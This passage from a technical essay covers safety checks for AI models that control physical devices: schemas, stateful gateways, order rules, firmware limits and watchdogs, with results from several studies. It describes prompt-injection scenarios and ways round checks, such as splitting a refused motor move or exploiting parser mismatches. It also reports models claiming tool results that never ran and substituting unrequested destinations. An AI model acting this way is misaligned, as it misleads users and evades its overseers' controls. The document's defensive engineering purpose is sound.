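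Most of the injected text in Yang's experiment went into the lamp's label, and 35 such labels passed DCP's rules on length and permitted characters. These labels are mostly a nuisance on a lamp, but "SAFE TO TOUCH" on a hotplate's display would be a serious hazard. The text has 13 characters, all letters and spaces, so it would satisfy the example rule in DCP's release notes. The hotplate would carry out the command correctly, and a person who believed the display could be burned.

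A text field is riskier still if another program interprets it. Some equipment accepts whole scripts, and a developer may offer the model a function with one text field for the script. The schema can then check that the script is text but not what it makes the machine do, so the manifest's other limits do not apply to that function's effects.

The usual remedy is a fixed list of permitted values, such as "ready", "hot" and "error", which the schema can enforce exactly. The display then cannot show a message that the developer did not anticipate. It can still show a false "ready", because the schema cannot check the temperature of the hotplate.

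### Rules that a validator ignores

A schema may also accept more than its author intended. The published version of the standard is called 2020-12, and Wright, Andrews and colleagues (2022), in *JSON Schema*, define its core. Dusseault and colleagues are revising it, but they warn developers not to adopt their draft yet in place of the versions in wide use. Here is a careless schema for the kettle:

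```json
{
  "properties": {
    "temperature": { "minimum": 30, "maximun": 100, "unit": "celsius" }
  }
}
```

It looks like a limit of 30 to 100 °C, but a validator would accept all of these messages:

| Message | Why it passes |
|---|---|
| `{"temperature": 150}` | The author misspelt `maximum`, and validators ignore keywords they do not recognise |
| `{"temperature": "150"}` | `minimum` applies only to numbers, and this value is text |
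| `{"temprature": 150}` | Unknown fields may appear unless the schema forbids them, and `temperature` is not a required field |
| `{"temperature": 98, "unit": "fahrenheit"}` | Again, nothing forbids the extra field |

JSON Schema has no keyword for units, so validators ignore `unit` just as they ignore the misspelt keyword. In both texts, a validator should treat a keyword it does not recognise as an annotation, a note that other software may use. Dusseault and colleagues add that the validator must otherwise ignore the keyword. So `"unit": "celsius"` can inform the model but cannot cause a refusal.

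The last message in the table contains the correct unit, but the kettle would still heat to 98 °C unless the server's author had written code to read the extra field. Adding `"additionalProperties": false` to the schema would make the validator refuse the message, which would indicate to the model that the kettle does not accept a unit.

API Design Matters' *Master JSON Schema's Subtleties* gives a similar example, in which a schema for three numeric fields also accepts a single number, a piece of text and an empty value, because the `properties` keyword restricts only objects. Schema authors can prevent most of these surprises by declaring the type of every value, listing the required fields and forbidding unknown ones. Misspelt keywords need a separate check that compares the schema itself with a list of allowed keywords.

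Two other keywords are easy to misread. `pattern` accepts any text that contains a match, so the pattern "es" matches "expression", an example from Wright and colleagues. A pattern meant to permit only letters therefore accepts any text with a letter in it, unless the author adds the symbols that mark the text's beginning and end. `format` can declare that a field contains, for instance, a date and time. Under the 2026 draft, validators must leave this check off by default, so a heater's start time could be "around six".

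Some problems arise before the schema applies, when a program called a parser turns the text of a message into values. JSON has no way to write "not a number" (NaN), the value that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Some parsers accept the word NaN anyway, and Python's standard one does so by default. Wright and colleagues warn that most validation keywords will always pass or always fail for values outside JSON. The result depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison, because every comparison of size with NaN is false. A check that rejects values greater than 100 lets NaN through, while a check that accepts only values up to 100 rejects it.

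Parsers also differ when a message contains the same field twice. Both versions of the standard leave the result undefined. According to Tim Bray's *JSON Lesson* (2013), such messages are legal, and parsers probably most often keep the last value. DZone's *Duplicate Keys in JSON Objects* adds that a parser may instead return every value or reject the message. No schema keyword can forbid the repetition, because the parser handles it before the schema is applied (McIntyre, *Is there any way to validate uniqueness of the object properties*, 2015).

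Two parsers can read the same message differently if it gives the temperature twice. If the gateway keeps the last value and the device keeps the first, the gateway may check 40 while the device acts on 150. A gateway can avoid the problem by writing a new message from the values it has checked, as DCP's does when it converts a call for the device. A gateway that forwards the original text depends on both parsers handling duplicates the same way.

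### Stricter schemas and what they cost

The simplest improvement is a tighter range. Numbers in Fahrenheit are too large for the kettle, so the developer would have to lower the maximum. To refuse 98, the maximum must be below 98, which would prevent the kettle from boiling water. The pump's mistaken numbers are too small, so the developer would raise the minimum. A range of 10 to 500 mL per hour meets the condition, since 500 is less than 60 times 10, but the pump could no longer deliver infusions slower than 10 mL per hour.

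Putting the unit in the field's name takes much less work. Dos Reis and Dravid call the field for the microscope's tilt `alpha_deg`, so a model has to write "deg" just before the number. This should make unit mistakes rarer, but a validator still cannot detect them, because 1.57 is a valid number of degrees even if the model calculated it in radians. Yang writes that showing the model the units in DCP's manifests eliminates "an entire class" of unit errors, but his experiment did not test this, because it did not compare models that had seen the units with models that had not.

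A required unit field lets the gateway convert a value before checking its range. For example, it can convert 72 labelled "fahrenheit" to 22 °C. If the model sends 72 and "celsius", the thermostat's range check still rejects the value. The field must allow more than one unit, however. If "celsius" is the only permitted value, the model has to write it even when the number is in Fahrenheit, so the gateway can't use the field to detect the mistake. Even with a choice of units, if the model labels 98 as Celsius by mistake, the kettle will heat the water nearly to boiling.

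Separate functions for each use can recover much of what a tighter range takes away. Instead of one function from 30 to 100 °C, the kettle could have three:

| Function | Accepted range | The same range in Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| `warm_water` | 30 to 60 °C | 86 to 140 |
| `steep_tea` | 70 to 95 °C | 158 to 203 |
| `boil_water` | No temperature field | None |

In the first two functions, the Fahrenheit value of every allowed temperature is above the Celsius limit, so both now reject the parent's 98. The kettle can still boil. The developer loses only the temperatures between 60 and 70 °C and those between 95 °C and boiling.

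The protection depends on the model choosing a function by what the user wants. A model that starts with the number may look for a function that accepts it. If a parent asks for water at 86 °F and the model passes 86 without converting it to 30 °C, `warm_water` will reject the number but `steep_tea` will accept it. Names that describe a purpose should help, since a request for a warm bottle matches `warm_water` whatever the number. For the same reason, a pump's functions would be better named after treatments than after "low" and "high" flow rates.

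Separate functions also take work to write and maintain. When Hong and colleagues moved from pouring to placing fruit in a bowl, they needed a new schema and a new template for the arm's movements, but could reuse the rest of the system. A long list of functions gives the model more chances to choose the wrong one, and users will eventually want something that no function covers. If the developer adds a general function such as `set_power` for those cases, the original problem returns.

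The most useful change for the immersion heater is a time limit. The function could take a number of seconds, up to 360, after which the heater would switch itself off. This would restrict the user very little, because a litre of water at 20 °C comes to the boil within 335 seconds. In six minutes the element can turn at most 0.16 litres of water into steam, so one call cannot empty a vessel that holds more than that. Eight calls in a row would still boil away the full litre, and the schema would accept all of them. The gateway would need a record of the previous seven calls to refuse the eighth.

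## Gateways that track state, order and rate

A gateway can refuse the eighth call to the immersion heater only if it has kept track of the first seven. A few lines of code could add up the seconds of heating the gateway has approved and refuse any call that would take the total above, say, 15 minutes. Fifteen minutes at full power bring a litre of water from 20 °C to the boil and turn about a quarter of it into steam, leaving about three-quarters of a litre in the vessel.

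Deciding when to reset the count is harder. Suppose the gateway resets it every hour, and the model uses the full 15 minutes each time. Even if the water cools to 20 °C between sessions, only 0.46 litres remain after the second session and 0.13 after the third, and the vessel runs dry about six minutes into the fourth. The count should reset when somebody refills the vessel, but the gateway cannot detect this unless a sensor measures the water or a person reports the refill.

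### What the gateway has to hold

A gateway that checks more than one message at a time needs an estimate of the device's present state, a record of earlier commands, and rules that refer to both. Let *x̂* be the estimate, *h* the record, and *A*(*x̂*, *h*) the set of commands the rules accept. The gateway forwards only safe commands if

> *A*(*x̂*, *h*) ⊆ *U*(*x*) for the state *x* that the device is actually in.

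Unlike a schema, a stateful gateway has to meet this condition only for the present state, so it can let a full kettle boil and refuse the same command when the kettle is empty. Safety then depends on how well the estimated state *x̂* matches the actual state *x*.

The gateway has to keep its record per device rather than per conversation. Otherwise, if two people in a house each have an assistant, the heater can run for 30 minutes on a limit of 15. The gateway also has to keep the count through a restart, or else treat the limit as used up after a restart until somebody has checked the water.

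*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a gateway with most of these parts. It sits between language models and an air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, which dries the air in a test chamber. Before each change of a setting, the gateway checks whether the setting is on the list allowed for the run, whether the value is in range, and whether a person has recently changed something on the plant. It then applies limits on the size of a single step, the total change within an hour, the cumulative change, and the time since the last change. After writing the new value, it reads the value back. It logs every command, accepted or refused.

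Each limit catches errors that the previous one misses. Suppose, for illustration, that a step may be at most 2 degrees and the total change within an hour at most 5. A mistyped target of 40 instead of 14 fails the step limit. A model that raises the target towards 40 in steps of 2 degrees passes the step limit, but the hourly limit stops it from going more than 5 degrees in an hour. The cumulative limit stops a drift that continues hour after hour.

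In live runs on the plant, the models brought the controlled quantity into its target band in 12 of 14 attempts, which shows that the limits left the models enough room to do the job. The runs did not include attacks, so they do not measure how many harmful commands the limits would stop.

Keeping a record of commands does not help if a necessary command never arrives. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on monitors for models that use tools, cites a classical result that a monitor of running programs can enforce only "safety properties", which in this literature are rules that something must never happen. A gateway that can only refuse commands cannot enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, such as the heater receiving a command to switch off, because if the model sends nothing, there is nothing to refuse. Monitors that can insert their own actions can enforce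 more. A gateway that can do this could send 0% itself when the time is up, provided its connection to the heater still works.

### Rules about order

Some commands are safe only after others. A cart should not leave before somebody has loaded it, and a heater in a water circuit should not start before the pump does.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules for software. It records every call with its inputs, its outputs and the state of the tools at that point, and checks whether the record would still satisfy the rules if the next call were added. One rule for a shop's assistant requires it to look up the customer successfully before it reads an order, and requires that the order belong to that customer.

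The extra conditions are the part worth copying for devices, because a rule that only requires the model to have called `start_pump` before `start_heater` is met even if the pump call failed. A better rule requires the flow sensor to have shown moving water after the call.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer-service tasks in retail and airline booking. It raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models also completed slightly more tasks. When a call breaks a rule, Agent-C has the model generate another until one complies or the retries run out. This works well for refunds, but with physical equipment the call that complies could be an action nobody asked for, as with retries after a schema refusal.

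A developer can also have software set the order of actions instead of the model. In Hong and colleagues' pouring robot, a fixed template sets the order, and the three checks on each call do not cover it. For a clear request, the model names the containers and the software runs pick, move, pour and place in that order. If the request is ambiguous, the model may inspect the scene or ask the user, but it has no access to the functions that move the arm until the ambiguity is resolved.

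Hong and colleagues tested the template's contribution by removing it and letting the model order the steps, while keeping the validation and collision checks. Successful trials fell from 29 of 40 to 19 of 40. A scripted robot with no model succeeded in 20 of 40, doing best on the simplest task and failing nine times out of ten on the most cluttered one. These results count only finished tasks, so they do not show how many failures were dangerous.

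### Five checks before each robot action

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, combine checks on state and order in one gateway and compare it with the same rules written into a prompt. In their system at Arizona State University, a language model plans missions for a team of robots but cannot operate them. A separate program, the Robot Orchestrator, holds the only connection to the robots. It contains no language model. Immediately before each action it checks that:

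1. the chosen robot has the requested function;
2. the arguments are valid, and the plan has not replaced an object or destination that the user named;
3. the step is the next one that the mission's rules allow;
4. the robot's present state meets the conditions for the step;
5. any value that has to come from another robot has arrived and is valid.

A schema could do the first check and part of the second. The other checks need the user's request, the state of the robots or a record of the mission so far. The orchestrator also marks each approved step as used, so the same approval cannot be used to send it twice.

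The fifth check is needed because some facts are not yet known when the model writes its plan. In the simulated test mission, a drone searches for a victim and a wheeled rover then drives to the position the drone found. The plan gives the rover's destination only as "victim", and the orchestrator fills in the coordinates when the rover is about to leave. The orchestrator refuses the step if the drone has published no position or the position is NaN.

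Liu and colleagues ran 20 missions in the simulator, 12 of them ordinary and eight with a fault. In four of the faulty missions a robot was unavailable, in two the user asked for a destination outside the permitted area, and in two the drone's search went wrong. The same model, gpt-5.4-mini, planned every mission under four conditions:

| Condition | Steps that used a real function correctly | False dispatches | Faulty missions blocked |
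|---|---|---|---|
| No list of functions | 51% | 53% | 0 of 8 |
| List of functions in the prompt | 96% | 23% | 0 of 8 |
| List and mission rules in the prompt | 96% | 23% | 0 of 8 |
| The same prompt, with the orchestrator enforcing the rules | 96% | 0% | 8 of 8 |

A false dispatch is a step sent to a robot even though its arguments are invalid or the robot is in the wrong state for it. Listing the available functions helped the model a great deal. Adding the mission rules to the prompt had no measurable effect, and it could not have affected the perception faults, because they arose after the model had written its plan. When the user asked for a destination outside the area, the model copied it unchanged into the plan. The orchestrator needs this copy because it can refuse the destination only if it appears in the plan.

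Without enforcement, the faulty step went out in all eight missions, and in six of them a robot moved. Robots that the software had marked as unavailable received commands, and a rover kept driving towards an invalid destination until the mission's 300-second time limit. In the other two missions, the robot's own navigation service rejected the malformed destination, so nothing moved.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether enforcement itself made the difference or the model had happened to write better plans in that condition. They used software stand-ins for a second team of robots, a humanoid that loads objects and a four-legged robot that carries them. The model wrote one plan per scenario, and they ran each plan through the system twice, once with enforcement and once without. Of the 35 steps, 9 were false dispatches without enforcement and none were with it.

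This comparison is well designed, and it settles the narrow point that a rule in code holds where the same rule in a prompt does not. The size of the effect is less informative about ordinary use, because every fault was of a kind that one of the five checks covers, and a correct program should catch all of them. The sample is also small. With eight of eight faults caught, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 68% to 100%, and it applies only to faults like those tested. The orchestrator blocked none of the 12 ordinary missions in the simulator.

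Liu and colleagues ran two trials on real robots, both with the request "bring me the red cube". When the person stood near the table, the humanoid handed over the cube. When the person was across the room, the humanoid loaded the cube onto the four-legged robot, and the orchestrator held that robot back until loading was complete. Liu and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from these trials. They also note that the orchestrator guarantees only what its checks cover, so it can approve a grasp that then fails.

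### A valid destination that nobody asked for

One request in the second set of scenarios was to carry the red cube to the rooftop helipad, which is not on the robots' list of places. The model's mistake depended on how much information it had. With no list of functions, it invented a function. With the list, it chose a real function but kept the impossible destination. With the mission rules as well, it sent the robot to `dropoff`, a listed place unrelated to the helipad.

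An ordinary schema check would refuse the first two plans and accept the third. Liu and colleagues call this retrieval-induced substitution, because the planner's extra information turns an error that software can detect into one that looks correct. Something similar happened in Yang's tests, where a model asked to set a lamp to an impossible brightness sent the nearest permitted value. A brightness of 100% is close to what the user wanted, but a robot that delivers a heavy object to the wrong room may leave it in someone's way.

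The orchestrator's second check caught the substitution by comparing the plan with the request. Most gateways cannot do this because the conversation stays with the host, so the gateway's author would have to get the user's own words without relying on the model. The comparison also has to allow for ordinary speech. A strict rule would refuse "the room with the printer" even though the user may well mean `room_b`, while a lenient rule might accept `dropoff` for the helipad. Liu and colleagues describe only one such substitution in detail and leave open how often different models make them.

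### Motors at a synchrotron

A synchrotron produces intense X-rays, and its experimental stations have many motors that position samples and detectors. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, describe an assistant for the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Its main job is analysing data, but it can also move motors through EPICS, the facility's control software. Before every motor command, the server runs five checks in code:

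| Check | What it needs besides the message |
|---|---|
| Target within the software limits | The limits for this motor |
| No limit switch already triggered | The switch's present reading |
| Move no larger than 50% of the motor's travel | The motor's present position |
| Speed within bounds | The bounds for this motor |
| Continuous movement ("jog") not too long | The maximum duration |

Tripathi and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios that invite a dangerous command, such as an instruction to ignore all limits and move to 999, and ran them with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a simulated controller. None of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. When the rules were only in a prompt of about 700 tokens, 15 of 200 trials did. Of those 15, nine had a single move that was too large, four had a target out of range, one followed an injected instruction, and one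 moved several motors at once.

Tripathi and colleagues call the 0 of 200 a result "by construction". Their test program passes the dangerous commands directly to the checks, so anyone can reproduce the result without a language model. Running four models therefore adds little to the evidence about the checks. The model runs mainly show how often models break a rule they have only read, which was 7.5% of the time in a single run. Every scenario called for a refusal, so a server that refused all commands would also have scored 0 of 200, and the suite cannot show how often the checks block a move that a scientist needs.

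The test also defines failure as breaking a rule. Most of the prompt-only failures were moves beyond 50% of travel, which the rule forbids. On a real instrument, some of these moves would be harmless, and some shorter moves would be harmful.

The checks use the motor's present state but, as the paper describes them, not earlier commands. Suppose a motor with 100 mm of travel stands at 5 mm. The server refuses a single move of 90 mm because it exceeds the 50% limit. Two moves of 45 mm each pass that limit and bring the motor to the same 95 mm, provided both end positions are within the software limits. The paper mentions no limit on the total. The limit per move is still useful against a slip such as an extra digit, because one slip rarely produces two moves that each pass. It is weaker against a model that responds to a refusal by dividing the move. A cumulative limit, like the one on the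 Korean air-handling plant, would detect this.

Two of the scenario types, contradictory commands and rapid moves of several motors, also involve more than one command. None of the five checks compares two motors, and the paper does not explain which check stops these commands. Perhaps the test commands also broke one of the simpler rules.

APEXA now also compares each model reply with its own log and refuses to present a result if no tool ran. Tripathi and colleagues had seen models report a complete comparison of two calibrations, including file sizes, although no command had run. In one version of this failure, the service that connects the assistant to the models dropped a tool call without reporting it, and the model described the result anyway. A rule that a robot may move only after calibration has to use the same kind of log, because a model's claim that it calibrated the robot is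 not evidence that it did.

### From a written rule to a running check

Many safety rules already exist as sentences in manuals. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, try to convert such sentences into checks for laboratory robots automatically. Their example is a rule for hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A language model turns the sentence into a fixed set of fields:

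| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

An ordinary program then converts the fields into a monitor, a small piece of code that runs before each matching action, and no language model takes part at this stage. The gateway keeps a list of each container's contents, volume, temperature and capacity. When the robot is about to pour acid into beaker B, the monitor looks up what B holds and blocks the action if the two substances appear in a table of incompatible pairs. If the monitor allows the pour, the gateway updates the list, so the monitor checks the next pour into B against the new contents.

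The same pour is therefore allowed or forbidden depending on the beaker's history. However, if a technician rinses B by hand or pours bleach into it, the gateway continues to use the old contents until somebody corrects the list. The program also rejects any rule it cannot convert, for example because it has no suitable type of monitor, and the robot then works without that rule unless somebody follows up.

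The paper's best-known result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. Both figures come from robots with monitors, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of adding a monitor. The first figure is for rules converted by an untuned model, and the second is for rules converted by the tuned version. Simple word matching, with no language model, gave 34.2%. These averages vary by six to nine points between the sources of rules that Yang and colleagues held out for testing.

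A separate test gives a clearer picture. It has 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios, which the researchers replay through the monitors:

| Who converted the rules | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | Safe scenarios blocked, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 34 | 9 |
| Tuned language model | 41 | 7 |
| Human annotators | 54 | 4 |

Even with perfectly translated rules, LabGuard missed 16 unsafe scenarios because it lacks the monitors needed to catch them, such as one that tracks the heat of a reaction. It missed another 13 because of the language model's translation errors. Better translation could recover at most those 13, and catching the other 16 requires new code.

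Yang and colleagues tested the monitors only in simulation. In laboratory tasks, the monitors changed or blocked at most 0.5% of the robot's steps, and the robot completed slightly more tasks with them than without, which is a good sign for usability. The safety layer itself counted the violations in these runs. For one deliberately difficult pouring task, they used an independent check, and violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. The limits on joint positions and speeds made the largest contribution, ahead of the chemical rules.

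### When the gateway's estimate is wrong

A stateful gateway fails if its information about the device is wrong. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) proposes a gateway that calculates the effect of each command on a power grid before releasing it. For a command to open a power line, the gateway calculates how the current would redistribute and refuses the command if part of the network would lose its connection or another line would exceed its rating. Rafy generated the commands with a random process, not a language model, and 421 of the 500 trials that simulated an attack contained an unsafe command. A schema check released the unsafe commands in all 421, and the new gateway released none of them.

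The zero is unsurprising, as Rafy makes clear, because the same calculation decided which commands counted as unsafe. The more useful experiment gave the gateway wrong information:

| Error in the gateway's information | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Each measured load off by up to 20% in either direction | 5.63% |
| Every line's true rating 20% lower than the gateway's figure | 30.09% |

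When many loads share one line, errors in both directions partly cancel out, but an error that always points the same way does not. A developer can allow for that kind of error by checking against a stricter limit. If a line's rating might be 20% too high, the gateway can refuse any command whose predicted flow exceeds 80% of the rating. This prevents overloads caused by the wrong rating, but when the rating is right, it also blocks acceptable flows between 80% and 100% of it.

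An old reading can be treated in the same way. The 1,000-watt heater warms a litre of water by 0.24 °C per second, so if the last reading was 50 °C and is a minute old, the water may now be at 64 °C. A gateway that has to keep the water below 60 °C must add 0.24 °C to the reading for every second of its age, and it should refuse further heating when the reading is too old to be useful. The delay also limits how fast a moving machine can safely travel.

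A fresh reading can also be wrong. At the Korean plant, one humidity sensor inside the chamber reads high, so the operators do not use it for judgements. Joo and Kim also mention a status flag that shows normal operation while the drying unit is in an abnormal cycle. A rule that permits a change only if the flag shows "normal" would permit it at the wrong time. Comparing two independent measurements helps, as long as the gateway refuses the change when they disagree.

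Conditions can also change after the gateway has approved a command. Hong and colleagues' robot checks its whole path against the scene before it moves, but has no feedback during the movement, so a hand that enters the path afterwards does not stop it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) simulated this kind of change in 1,000 random trials. Checking beforehand worked about equally well in every system that did it, but a robot without monitoring during execution always carried on unsafely when conditions changed. With monitoring, this happened in 22.2% of cases. The monitor detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution.

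### Writing the rules, and refusing too much

Someone has to write and maintain these rules. Five people with a background in chemistry or robotics reviewed each of LabGuard's initial 203 rules and every paraphrase. Liu and colleagues wrote four sets of mission rules by hand for each team of robots, and they list growth beyond hand-written rules as an open question. They generated the model's prompt and the orchestrator's checks from the same file, which avoids the common problem of the two becoming inconsistent.

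Kamath and colleagues report that the leading language models can translate plain-language policies into Agent-C's rules. However, LabGuard's tuned model reproduced a rule's exact condition in only 23% of cases when the rules came from an unfamiliar source, so a person should at least read each converted rule before it controls equipment.

Operators can easily neglect to update a plant's description. Joo and Kim used four real incidents from their plant as test cases, and the operators had added the lessons of only two to the description. One of the four was a series of setting changes made from outside the server that the assistant uses. A gateway that counts only the commands it has forwarded would leave such changes out of its hourly total.

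More rules also mean more refusals of harmless commands. LabGuard blocked 4 of 30 safe scenarios even with rules that people had converted. A household might tolerate that rate for a while, but a laboratory probably would not, and operators who keep getting wrong refusals look for ways to switch off the checks.

Refusing a command can also be dangerous. When Rafy's gateway refuses one, the grid stays as it is and a human operator gets a list of the violated limits. Rafy left out trials in which the grid was unsafe before the command. If a line carries 130% of its rating and the model proposes a change that would bring it down to 110%, the predicted state still breaks the limit, so the gateway refuses the change and the line stays at 130%. A better rule would compare the predicted state with what happens if the gateway does nothing, and accept a command that clearly makes the grid safer.

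## Limits in the device's own firmware

The heater's firmware can read the temperature sensor ten times a second, so it does not rely on an old reading, as a gateway may. Because the firmware switches the heating element, every command has to pass through it. The firmware has no record of the conversation, so its limits have to be rules about the machine, such as how hot it may get and how long it may run.

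### A heater that limits itself

Such rules for the 1,000-watt immersion heater in a litre of water take only a page of code. The numbers in this sketch are illustrative, and the temperature sensor sits on the heating element. Every ten seconds, the gateway sends a heartbeat, a short message that shows it is still running.

```
on command(power, seconds):
    if power == 0:                  target = 0; accept
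    if not (0 < power <= 100):      refuse "power"
    if not (0 < seconds <= 360):    refuse "seconds"
    if locked:                      refuse "press the button"
    target  = power
    stop_at = now + seconds
    accept

on heartbeat:
    last_heartbeat = now

on button press:
    heated = 0
    locked = false

every 0.1 seconds:
    t = element temperature
    if not (-10 <= t <= 130):       locked = true
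    if heated >= 900:               locked = true
    if locked or now >= stop_at or now - last_heartbeat > 30:
        target = 0
    output = min(target, output + 2)
    set element to output
    heated = heated + 0.1 * output / 100
```

The two range checks accept only values inside the range, so they also refuse NaN. `stop_at` ends each command after six minutes at most, and `heated` adds up the seconds of full-power heating across all commands. If the model keeps sending six-minute calls, the firmware locks the heater halfway through the third.

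Only the button on the heater clears the lock, and a model cannot press it. A person can still clear the lock without adding water. The developer should also make the heater start up locked, because otherwise unplugging it would reset the count.

The temperature check catches an empty vessel, in which the element soon passes 130 °C, and some broken sensors. *AI Agents & The Physical World*, a set of lecture slides from Babeș-Bolyai University, describes a faulty sensor that reports −50 °C, after which the model turns the heater to maximum and starts a fire. With the temperature check, a reading of −50 °C locks the heater. A sensor stuck at 20 °C would pass this check, so the firmware for many 3D printers also checks that the temperature rises while the heater is on.

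The firmware accepts a command for zero power before it checks anything else. If it checked the duration first, it would reject an "off" command with no duration, and the element would stay on.

### Refusing a value or clamping it

When a number is out of range, firmware can refuse the command or clamp the number, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted value. A refusal leaves the device doing whatever it was doing, which is dangerous if the command was meant to reduce something. If the heater is at 100% and a program with a rounding error sends −1 to switch it off, the heater refuses the command and stays at 100%.

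Clamping would have turned −1 into 0, the intended value. But it also turns 150 into 100, so a corrupted or mistaken number becomes the strongest command the device permits, and the sender may still receive an ordinary success message.

*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running robots in which a check called SafetyGuard examines every movement command before it goes to the robot. Depending on the rule broken, SafetyGuard refuses the command, replaces it with a safe halt, or limits the value if somebody has explicitly authorised this. A related rule for converting commands between formats lets the software move values into range only when this preserves the intended meaning, and requires it to reject malformed commands instead of silently repairing them. SafetyGuard records a code for each intervention, which helps an investigator distinguish a blocked command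 from one that the robot failed to carry out.

Matter, the smart-home standard, uses both responses. A Matter device stores its settings as attributes, many of which have constraints. A thermostat's heating set-point, the temperature it heats towards, is stored in whole hundredths of a degree Celsius, with default limits of 7 and 30 °C. If a controller writes a value outside the limits, the device should leave the set-point unchanged and return the status `CONSTRAINT_ERROR`. A gateway that treats 72 °F as 72 °C writes 7200, which the thermostat rejects. A gateway that omits the scaling writes 72, which means 0.72 °C and is also out of range.

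Matter also has a command that raises or lowers the set-point by a given amount. The open-source Matter code (2024 copy hosted by BoxMatrix) clamps the result to the limit. If the limit is 30 °C, the set-point is 28 °C and someone asks for five degrees more, the set-point becomes 30 °C. Clamping suits this command because the user is asking for a warmer or cooler room more than for an exact temperature. The gateway should still read the set-point afterwards, or the assistant may tell the user that the room will warm to 33 °C.

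### Matter's thermostat limits and lock codes

A Matter thermostat can have two pairs of heating limits. The manufacturer fixes the absolute limits, and an owner can set narrower ones, such as a maximum of 24 °C for a nursery. According to the revision history in Pigweed's copy of the thermostat definition, the default values of the adjustable limits now fall within the absolute ones.

Changing the adjustable limits requires a higher privilege than changing the set-point. An assistant that adjusts the heating needs only the lower privilege. With the higher one, a model could raise the nursery's maximum to 30 °C and then change the set-point to 30 °C. Both commands would be valid, although the model still could not exceed the absolute limit.

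Some limits depend on another setting stored in the device. Espressif's documentation for Matter thermostats on its chips requires the cooling set-point to be at least 2.5 °C above the heating set-point in automatic mode, which stops the two systems from working against each other. If the cooling set-point is 24 °C, a heating set-point of 21 °C is valid but 22 °C is not. A fixed schema for the heating command could not enforce this limit, because it changes with the cooling set-point.

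Hubs often check the limits too. In a log from June 2025 in the SmartThings forum thread *Midea matter support issue*, the hub's software refused a set-point of 70.9 for an air conditioner with a range of 16 to 30. The number was probably in Fahrenheit, since 70.9 °F is 21.6 °C, an ordinary room temperature. The range check caught the unit mistake, but the user still could not set that temperature.

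A gateway's copy of the limits can become outdated, so it is better to read them from the device. According to the Matter Handbook, version 1.6, released in June 2026, lets devices report their operating limits more consistently. It also adds Thermostat Suggestions, which let a controller propose a setting that the thermostat can accept or reject. iClarified's *Matter 1.6 Brings NFC Setup, Joint Fabric, and Smarter Thermostats* (2026) reports that this feature should better respect users' preferences. It suits a language model well because the final decision stays with the thermostat.

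Matter has an option for door locks called `RequirePINforRemoteOperation`. When it is on, the lock refuses any remote lock or unlock command without a valid PIN. The lock cannot identify who supplied the PIN, so the protection depends on where the PIN is kept. If the gateway stores it and adds it to every unlock command, a model following a hostile instruction can open the door as easily as before. If the user tells the assistant the PIN, it stays in the conversation, where a later hostile instruction could lead the model to use it. The option works best if the user enters the PIN each time in a separate app that the model cannot read. The assistant's session should also lack the administrator rights needed to turn the option off.

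### Limits on change and running time

A rate limit restricts how quickly an output may change or how often a device accepts commands. In the heater code, the power rises by at most two percentage points every tenth of a second, so it takes at least five seconds to go from 0 to 100%. This matters little for an immersion heater, but on a motor a similar line of code prevents a jump from standstill to full speed.

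The heater's limit applies only to increases. If it also applied to decreases, the element would take five seconds to switch off. For a vehicle, neither choice is always safe, because slow braking lengthens the stopping distance and sudden braking can tip the load.

If a motor's firmware limits it to one command per second and discards the others, it may discard a command to stop. If it queues them instead, the stop command has to wait behind older commands to move. The firmware should therefore exempt stop commands from the limit.

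Matter locks can also limit attempts by shutting down for a set time after several wrong codes. With five attempts followed by a one-minute shutdown, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 33 hours. The lock rejects even the right code during a shutdown, so a faulty assistant that keeps sending an old PIN could stop the household from using a valid one.

A device that reaches its maximum run time usually switches off. That is right for a kettle, but dangerous for a pump that cools a hot machine or a motor that holds up a weight. A room heater that shuts down after eight hours could let the pipes freeze on a winter night. Falling back to a low setting is safer for a heater, and Matter's default minimum of 7 °C provides frost protection. A command from the model to set 0 °C returns an error, but the model can still send a valid command to switch the heating off completely.

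### When the commands stop

A watchdog is a timer that puts a device into a safe state when commands or heartbeats stop arriving. Without one, a device that loses its connection holds the last value it received. This is the best response for a lamp, because the lights shouldn't go out whenever the Wi-Fi fails. But a heater or a moving robot would keep carrying out its last command, and nobody could change it.

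The developer can base the time limit on the harm that could occur before it expires. The heater's limit is 30 seconds without a heartbeat, long enough for 1,000 watts to warm the litre by about 7 °C. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 15 metres in 30 seconds. With a limit of a tenth of a second, it would travel 5 centimetres before it started to brake, but a brief gap in the radio connection would also stop it.

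A language model cannot send a message ten times a second, so another program has to send the heartbeats. If the gateway sends them, they may continue after the application with the model has crashed. PhyAgentOS therefore monitors heartbeats from several components, including the service that generates the robot's movements and the program that controls the robot. If one stops sending them, the supervising program cancels the session and ends it in a controlled way. PhyAgentOS also limits how long a batch of movements stays valid, so a robot should not keep working through an old batch after losing contact with its planner. A simple heater can rely on its maximum run time instead.

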